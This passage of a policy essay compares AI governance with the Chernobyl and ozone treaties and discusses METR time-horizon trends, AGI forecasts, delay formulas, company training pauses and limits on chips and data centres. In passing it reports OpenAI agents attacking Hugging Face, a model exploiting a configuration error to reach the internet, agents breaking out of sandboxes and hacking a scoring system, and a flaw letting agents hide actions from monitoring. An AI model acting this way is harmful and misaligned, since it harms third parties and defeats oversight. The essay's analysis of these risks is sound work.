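The response so far looks more like the response to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. A senator opened an investigation of OpenAI, and companies made voluntary promises. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September is the closest counterpart to the 1986 duty to warn, but it remains unclear what must be reported. By the end of November, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response.

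### How AI measures up

No international body for AI has what the IAEA had in 1986: technical staff, experience in drafting treaties, and the trust of rival powers. The UN panel is only allowed to summarise research, and the talks between the United States and China are new. But some of the groundwork that made the Chernobyl conventions quick does exist for AI. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious incidents, so diplomats drafting a treaty on incident warnings could copy much of the text, though they have no comparable model for a treaty that limits training.

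*A clear cause.* OpenAI quickly traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and outside investigators confirmed much of what had happened, but they needed the company's cooperation. In 1986, a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had disclosed the accident. Nobody has a similar instrument for AI, so if a developer kept quiet, a victim might not be able to tell whether the attackers were AI agents or human criminals. The cause would be even harder to establish after a biological attack, since investigators would have to show that the attackers could not have succeeded without a model's help.

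*Harm across borders.* Software crosses borders more easily than fallout, so an AI accident could affect many countries within hours. No AI accident has yet done so on a scale that voters would notice. Governments also disagree about the largest dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems. Molina and Rowland's warning was theoretical too, but other chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory and later look for its products over Antarctica. No agreed experiment would show whether a future model would escape human control. Testers can measure part of the danger by repeating the conditions of the 2026 incidents and counting how often agents break out, but an agent that hacks a scoring system is still far less capable than one that can disempower humanity.

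*Political interests.* President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, but that does not commit China to slowing AI development. Each government fears that holding back would give the other a military advantage. CFCs had military uses too, but no country could dominate another by making more of them.

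Politics can change quickly, though. Reagan's government went from indifference to leading the ozone talks in about five years, and the cost-benefit study that settled the argument appeared in the last of those years. Governments also adopted the Chernobyl conventions during the Cold War, although those conventions did not require either side to give up any power. A treaty limiting frontier AI would require the United States to give up part of a lead it values.

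*Ready solutions.* Legislators have draft bans, compute thresholds and emergency powers, but frontier AI has no substitute. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, whereas customers of AI companies want the greater capability that a restriction would limit. Existing models could stay in use during a pause. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits but would not replace a general model that can do most of a programmer's work.

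The Fukushima amendment suggests that a restriction might meet less resistance if it applies only to technology that has not been built yet. Countries objected much less to rules for unbuilt reactors than to rules for those already supplying electricity. Likewise, taking away AI models that customers already use would create many more opponents than limiting future models.

### Sunstein's and Barrett's tests applied to AI

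On Sunstein's account, the United States would lead if its officials expected large gains at low cost even from acting alone. For a restriction on AI, the calculation might be written as

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *L* is the loss from a disaster, Δ*p* the amount by which the restriction lowers its probability, and *C* the benefits given up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a restriction would cost $1 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks it would lower the probability by ten points will find the case overwhelming, and someone who thinks the figure is a hundredth of a point will find the restriction absurd. Both can accept the same formula.

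The EPA could estimate the harm from ozone loss in cases of skin cancer, a disease doctors already knew well. No comparable estimate exists for the worst AI disasters, because none has happened. A national restriction on AI could slow the leading American companies at first, but it would reduce the danger less as developers elsewhere caught up. The ozone figures for 2100 show the same weakness in national restrictions.

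AI does better on Barrett's test in one respect, because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Members of a treaty could deny advanced chips to outsiders, much as members of the ozone treaty did with CFCs. Chips are also much easier to identify at a border than the carbon emitted in making a product.

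The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten if China refuses to join a treaty. It could instead offer China more chips for joining, but that would give China more of the computing power the treaty was meant to control, so inspectors would have to check how developers used it. Chips would have less influence over governments that already have large stocks or can make adequate ones themselves. Trade limits also can't recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

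The small number of leading AI developers also favours regulation. Six company chiefs at one White House meeting represented much of the American industry. The ozone treaties worked partly because a few producers could change an entire market. Having so few AI developers makes them easier to supervise, though not easier to persuade, and gives each a strong reason to fear being the only one to stop.

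### Companies that ask for limits

Some of those developers now say they want limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

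Supporters of regulation can point to DuPont, which fought limits on CFCs for years and then supported them. Industry support made it harder for other opponents to claim that limits would be ruinous, and statements by Amodei and Altman may do the same for AI. Like DuPont in 1986, Amodei wants slower growth under common rules and rejects a complete stop.

The parallel is weaker for financial incentives. DuPont sold many other chemicals, and it expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. According to Sunstein, DuPont also warned that an agreement had to be broad to keep production from moving to countries outside it. Frontier models are Anthropic's and OpenAI's main business, and neither company has a safer product that a ban would force customers to buy. They could still gain protection from competition. Rules that slow every developer equally would let the leaders be more cautious without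 falling behind, and expensive rules could also keep smaller rivals out.

The warnings could be true despite these motives. DuPont stood to profit from ending CFC production, and ending it still helped the ozone layer. But the motives suggest which laws the companies will support. A leading developer has good reasons to back audits and a common pace, and much weaker ones to back a ban that would end its main line of work. The test of its sincerity is whether it supports a specific binding bill, as DuPont eventually accepted a specific date for ending production.

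### How much a few famous cases can show

The five conditions come from four main cases. If each condition is either met or not, there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases can illustrate at most four of them. The sample is too small to show whether all five conditions are necessary, or whether one matters far more than the others.

The conditions in this comparison were also chosen after the outcomes were known. This is a particular problem for political alignment, because the clearest evidence that governments' interests were aligned is often that they signed a treaty. In early 1986, an observer could reasonably have doubted that the United States, Europe and the chemical industry would agree on CFC limits by the end of 1987.

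Other researchers draw different lessons from the Montreal Protocol's success. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* emphasises that the danger of ozone loss was easy to explain, scientists agreed about it, substitutes were available and the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024), which seeks to apply the treaty's lessons to drug-resistant infections, instead credits the treaty's equity, flexibility and accountability. The first explanation suggests that ozone negotiators were lucky in the problem they faced, while the second suggests that AI negotiators could copy their methods, and one case is not enough to decide between them.

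The sample also favors famous cases. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and Chernobyl because it was terrible. Few people study warnings that officials ignored without obvious consequences, or small technical agreements that attracted little attention. A sample of crises also leaves out treaties that governments reached without a disaster, such as the 1959 agreement to keep Antarctica free of military activity and the 1967 agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

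The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying obstacles to an AI treaty than for calculating its chances. They are most convincing where a case shows how an obstacle worked, as when owners of old reactors defeated the Fukushima amendment. On that reading, the most serious obstacles for AI are the lack of a substitute and the military rivalry. Governments could build an institution or agree on incident reports in a few years if they wanted to, but negotiation cannot make a more capable model less useful.

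### Acting before proof

Some critics of early restrictions fear that governments will act on a mistaken warning, regulate the wrong thing, and find that nobody believes the next warning. In 1976 the American government expected a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis. In a milder example from AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 because of possible misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous.

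People usually reply that governments limited CFCs before anyone had proved the danger, in both the spray bans and the Montreal Protocol. Waiting for certainty would have allowed more chlorine into an atmosphere that takes decades to recover.

This history also partly supports the critics. By 1982, estimates of future ozone loss had fallen, and Sunstein records that members of the American delegation said they would not have banned the sprays in 1977 had they known what they had since learned. The ban looked like an overreaction for a few years, but severe ozone loss was already appearing over Antarctica, and the ban later proved justified.

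The spray ban survived those doubts because it cost little. A restriction on frontier AI would cost much more, so similar doubts could lead to its repeal. Scheduled reviews like the ozone treaty's would offer some protection, because governments could tighten or loosen a limit as the evidence changed without repealing the law. Reviews would help less if the disaster were sudden and permanent, because the evidence for a stricter limit might not appear until the harm occurs.

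## How much time there is: AI's measured pace and the forecasts

Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions in five months, but took about ninety months to go from the first HFC proposals to the Kigali Amendment. Whether either pace would be fast enough for AI depends on how soon developers could build the systems that lawmakers want to restrict. Forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters interpret the same measurements differently and partly because they are predicting different events.

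### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known measure comes from METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. AI models often work much faster than people, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

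METR times experts on a set of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to the models. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI trends. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour.

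*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a test set with more long tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026), from the AI Futures Project, used the new data, added later models, and estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

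These tasks no longer measure the newest models well. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. By May the best model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give only a lower bound on its time horizon. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay experts for days or weeks of work on each one.

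On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How far to trust the doubling time

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an informal reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times, such as those from tasks that few people attempted or nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because an error that affects all the human times equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. At a four-month doubling time, an error that large moves the date of a given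 horizon by about five months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed part of this easy stretch in 2024, which may exaggerate the acceleration since then. But growth continued beyond it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and a year later the best model had reached at least 16 hours. That is about three doublings in a year, although METR changed its tasks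 in between.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) states that all of them involve software or research, and that the data for other kinds of work are weaker. A horizon of 16 hours therefore does not mean that a model can do two days of a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a separate measure that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rise for models without this ability at 6 points a year. It also finds that progress sped up by 90 percent on the index in April 2024 and by 40 percent on METR's series that October.

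The index's growth has not slowed since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend. The record was 142.7 in December 2024, so it has risen by an average of about 16 points a year. The two measures agree on the direction, but they may share a bias. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

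### Evidence from inside the companies

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In a report published on 5 November 2026, they estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes perhaps 80 percent of it to AI's help with research.

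This suggests that the third deadline, the point at which AI speeds up its own development, may be close. Anthropic had set itself a related threshold of AI enabling two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that the company said in August that its models had not reached that threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because it might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to advance quickly. METR notes that the estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

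The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one could read the public models alone as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight, but they are compatible with a doubling for the company as a whole. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

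1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.55 and *s* = 12, the result is about 2. Even infinitely fast AI could raise it only to 2.2, because people would still take just as long to do the other 45 percent of the work. Further acceleration depends on whether AI can take over more of that work.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Their success rate had risen since March from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

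Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data on real work with the horizons that benchmarks imply. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

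OpenAI's percentages support both sides. Fitting METR's curve to them, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, shows the 50% horizon rising from about 0.9 to 2.4 hours in seven months. It doubled every five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of task lengths. It suggests that agents are quickly getting better at completing longer tasks some of the time but remain unreliable on short ones. A company can use such agents to speed up its research, but cannot yet replace its researchers with them.

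### Treaties measured in doublings

Dividing a regulatory lag by the doubling time gives the number of times the horizon would double before a rule arrived.

| Precedent | Lag to adoption | Doublings at 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Ozone hole paper to the Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 9.6 | 7 | 4 |
| First HFC proposals to the Kigali Amendment | About 90 months | 31 | 22.5 | 13 |

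Seven doublings multiply a horizon by 128, which turns 16 hours into about 2,000, or a year of full-time work. AI negotiations that took as long as the ozone talks would therefore begin when models could do two-day tasks and might end when they could do year-long ones.

The HFC figure illustrates how much faster AI is moving than regulation and is not a forecast. After 22.5 doublings, a 16-hour horizon would be about 47,000 years of one person's work, too long for anyone to build a test. Some limit on chips, electricity, money or data would probably slow the trend long before then, or AI would have changed so much that the measure no longer meant anything.

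Equal numbers of doublings also do not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale for AI works like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same size. The conversion can show that the HFC talks were slow relative to AI, but not how much more dangerous AI would have become during them.

### What the forecasts are about

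A lawmaker needs to know when AI will reach a particular threshold. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he saw an even chance of reaching it by then.

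The METR report then changed the group's forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is harder, and is reached when a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

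| Source of the date | Milestone | Date | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Up to 12 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, a target | 15 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About 18 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | 20 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 70 |
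| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2050 | About 282 |

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions, and about 1,900 volunteers contributed to the 2032 date. Its criteria for the first general system include a physical test, assembling a complicated model car. OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may set to motivate its staff or impress investors.

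The last date, 2050, is the median expert forecast for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research, and so pass the self-improvement deadline, while still falling short of the best teachers or judges. The 2050 date is therefore a poor guide to how long governments have to regulate self-improvement.

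### Why some people expect 2027

Those who expect the deadline soon argue mainly that better models speed up research, which then produces better models, so past trends understate future progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Epoch AI's figures also show no sign of a compute shortage, since Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

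Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", or judgment about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending the growth in how much work Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gave a median of February 2027.

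Several of these results depend on the METR report or on other information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in that information would shift most of them together. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied. This could mean that progress is faster than even bold forecasters expected, but it also shows that the model was unreliable. The group published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

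Mowshowitz also expects very fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why others expect longer

Sceptics can accept nearly every benchmark result and still expect a much later date, because benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to check. Research also requires choosing a worthwhile question, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and deciding when to give up on an idea. METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

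If AI's judgment improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck however quickly it writes code. Experiments also take time, and a researcher with ten times as many ideas does not get ten times as many chips to test them. Some recent progress may also be hard to repeat, because it came from expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of developers' training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

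Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and call this a huge weakness of forecasts based on METR's trend. An AI that can complete each task in a job separately may still be unable to do the job, because the job also involves remembering past decisions, dealing with colleagues and recovering from mistakes. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, would require solving the same problem in every office profession, including those with little good training data.

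The slow forecasts also have weaknesses. According to the institute, recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its panel answered before METR studied Anthropic. OpenAI's data also show real improvement on messy work in only seven months. The evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility for automated AI research, but it depends too much on checkable tasks and undisclosed data for 2027 to be the only date worth planning for.

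### How much delay a rule would gain

A rule could slow development without stopping it. Suppose that developers would reach a dangerous threshold *D* months from now at full speed. A rule takes effect after *L* months and cuts the pace to a fraction *f*. When it takes effect, *D* − *L* months of full-speed progress remain, and these now take (*D* − *L*)/*f* months. The delay gained is therefore

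(*D* − *L*) × (1/*f* − 1) if *L* < *D*, and zero otherwise.

If the threshold is 36 months away at the current pace and a rule halves that pace after 24 months, developers reach the threshold after 48 months, a gain of 12 months. If the rule takes effect after 12 months, the gain doubles to 24 months. If it takes effect after 24 months but the threshold is 120 months away, the gain is 96 months.

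The formula assumes that the rule covers every developer that could reach the threshold first, and that it works fully from its first day. Companies might hurry to train large models before the rule took effect. A constant *f* also means that the restriction keeps its strength as models improve and is not repealed early. A rule that halved the pace for only 24 months would gain at most 12 months, no matter how far away the threshold was. The size of *f* depends on what the rule restricts and who can avoid it.

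Uncertainty about *D* makes a slow rule more valuable than a single best guess suggests. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 12 or 70 months away, and a rule that halves the pace takes effect after 24 months. The rule causes no delay in the first case and delays the threshold by 46 months in the second, an average of 23. Using the average distance of 41 months would give a delay of only 17. A law that will probably come too late can still be worth passing if the threshold has a good chance of being farther away.

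The next table applies the formula to the precedents, assuming that an AI process starts in December 2026 and takes as long as each precedent did. Each lag ends when the rule took effect, and *f* is one half. The numbers are months of delay gained, and "too late" marks a rule that would miss the deadline.

| Precedent | Lag in months | Early: December 2027 | Middle: October 2032 | Late: mid-2050 |
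|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the duty to warn | 6 | 6 | 64 | 276 |
| ChatGPT to China's generative AI measures | 8½ | 3½ | 61½ | 273½ |
| California's first bill to SB 53 in force | 23 | Too late | 47 | 259 |
| Ottawa conference to the mine ban in force | 29 | Too late | 41 | 253 |
| Ozone hole paper to the freeze on CFCs | 50 | Too late | 20 | 232 |
| EU AI Act proposal to duties on general-purpose models | 51 | Too late | 19 | 231 |
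| First HFC proposals to the first cuts | About 117 | Too late | Too late | 165 |
| First CFC warning to the freeze | 181 | Too late | Too late | 101 |
| UN climate resolution to Kyoto's first limits | 229 | Too late | Too late | 53 |
| Charney report to Kyoto's first limits | 342 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

For seven of the ten precedents, whether the rule arrives in time depends on the forecast. Someone who cites the ozone hole and someone who cites the Kyoto Protocol should both conclude that a rule would come too late for the early deadline but in time for the late one. The choice of precedent matters most for the 2032 deadline, which a rule would meet at the ozone treaty's pace but miss at the HFC amendment's. Counting from Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack in July 2026 would shorten each remaining lag by about five months, but would not change which precedents meet which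 deadlines.

Only the two quickest precedents meet the 2027 deadline, and neither restricted development. A general pause in the United States has little chance before January 2029, 25 months away, unless politics changes. If it took effect then and halved the pace of AI progress, it would not delay a threshold reached in 2027 or 2028, but it would delay one expected in October 2032 by 45 months.

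## Whether a rule that passes would slow development

The estimated delay of 45 months is based on the assumption that a rule would halve the pace of AI progress. No government has yet limited AI development in a way that would let anyone test this assumption. The closest evidence comes from companies that stopped some of their own work in 2026, and from rules with other aims, such as limits on data centres and chip exports.

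### Companies that paused

OpenAI paused some of its AI work twice in 2026. OpenAI writes that after it found in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, it also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next major model, Astra. Smaller training runs then went ahead under stricter controls. OpenAI held a larger one until 28 August, 39 days after it discovered its agents' role in the attack.

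The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access.

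Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

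These episodes show that developers can stop frontier training at short notice, which answers one practical objection to a legal pause. They are much weaker evidence of how far a legal pause would slow progress. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and other research continued during the first. Even if all progress had stopped, the delay would have been only about a fifth of the time METR's time horizon takes to double at the four-month rate.

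OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could require outside verification of such fixes before training restarted. It could also make every company in the country pause training at once, so that none lost ground to a domestic rival by being careful.

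### Limits on data centres

American states and towns have begun to restrict AI data centres, mostly because residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise. On 14 July Governor Hochul of New York ordered a pause on state permits for new or expanded data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts projects whose applications were already complete, and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to The National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Hochul's office expects the pause to last up to a year, though the order sets no limit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a stricter freeze, starting at 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States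 Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only to data centres above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects already approved. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where campaigners also want to amend the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. By mid-November they had collected about 150,000 of the more than 459,000 signatures they will probably need, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

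Companies now build frontier data centres that use about a gigawatt, or 40 times Ohio's proposed limit, so the amendment would keep such sites out of the state but not out of the country. In CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), the industry analyst Baron Fung expects developers to move projects elsewhere rather than abandon them. The data centre operator Digital Realty made the same prediction about New York in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), although it had an interest in discouraging the pause.

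CNA also reports that American data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, despite local opposition. That growth came before New York's order and the November votes, so it is not evidence of whether those limits worked. State limits are unusually easy to avoid, because a company can move to the next state and keep its staff, suppliers and customers. A national limit would be harder to avoid. Congress has concentrated on who pays for the electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and protection for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring.

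### Chip exports and disclosure laws

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the government banned those too a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model behind its R1 system on about 2,000 of the slower chips. R1, released in January 2025, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters could cite a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

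Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses an estimate that American models are still about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead isn't a measure of how much the chip export controls slowed Chinese developers, who might have been just as far behind without them, or might have overtaken the Americans. Smuggling, stockpiles and chips rented in other countries also weakened the controls. The experience with these controls is reasonable evidence that a shortage of chips hinders a developer, and that a capable developer will find ways to do more with fewer, but it isn't enough to estimate how many months a compute limit would gain.

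Disclosure and audit laws show little sign of having slowed AI development. The top score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at least as fast after the EU's and California's rules took effect. That trend could hide a small effect, but the laws mostly require documents that the leading companies were already writing.

Laws that make companies publish their safety policies may influence development indirectly. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold partly because early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Outsiders can notice when a company ignores its published policy. But a company can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February.

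### How restrictions lose force

A limit on training compute weakens as developers learn to get more from each operation. Let *C* be the compute needed today for some ability, *K* the legal limit, and *r* the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The limit stops keeping that ability out of reach after

log(*C*/*K*) ÷ log(*r*) years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training limit of 10²⁴ operations and puts DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about four times that. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a developer could train a model as capable as R1 within the limit after about 15 months. To keep the capability allowed under the limit constant, governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year.

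Developers can also split a training run across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large run. With cooling, 5,000 modern chips draw roughly 10 megawatts, so each site would fall below the 25-megawatt limits on many Ohio ballots.

Exemptions give developers another way to avoid a rule. New York exempts data centres used mainly for research, and an AI company might claim that a site for training experimental models qualifies. The ozone treaty's exemption for feedstock also seemed minor when governments wrote it, but it proved more important.

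Finally, an agency has to find out whether anyone is breaking the rule. For that it needs people who can judge a company's account of a training run, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Without them, even an agency with strong legal powers could do little to enforce the rule.

### What a country gains by acting alone

A national rule is weakened most by developers abroad, who can keep working. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers in another country caught up. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

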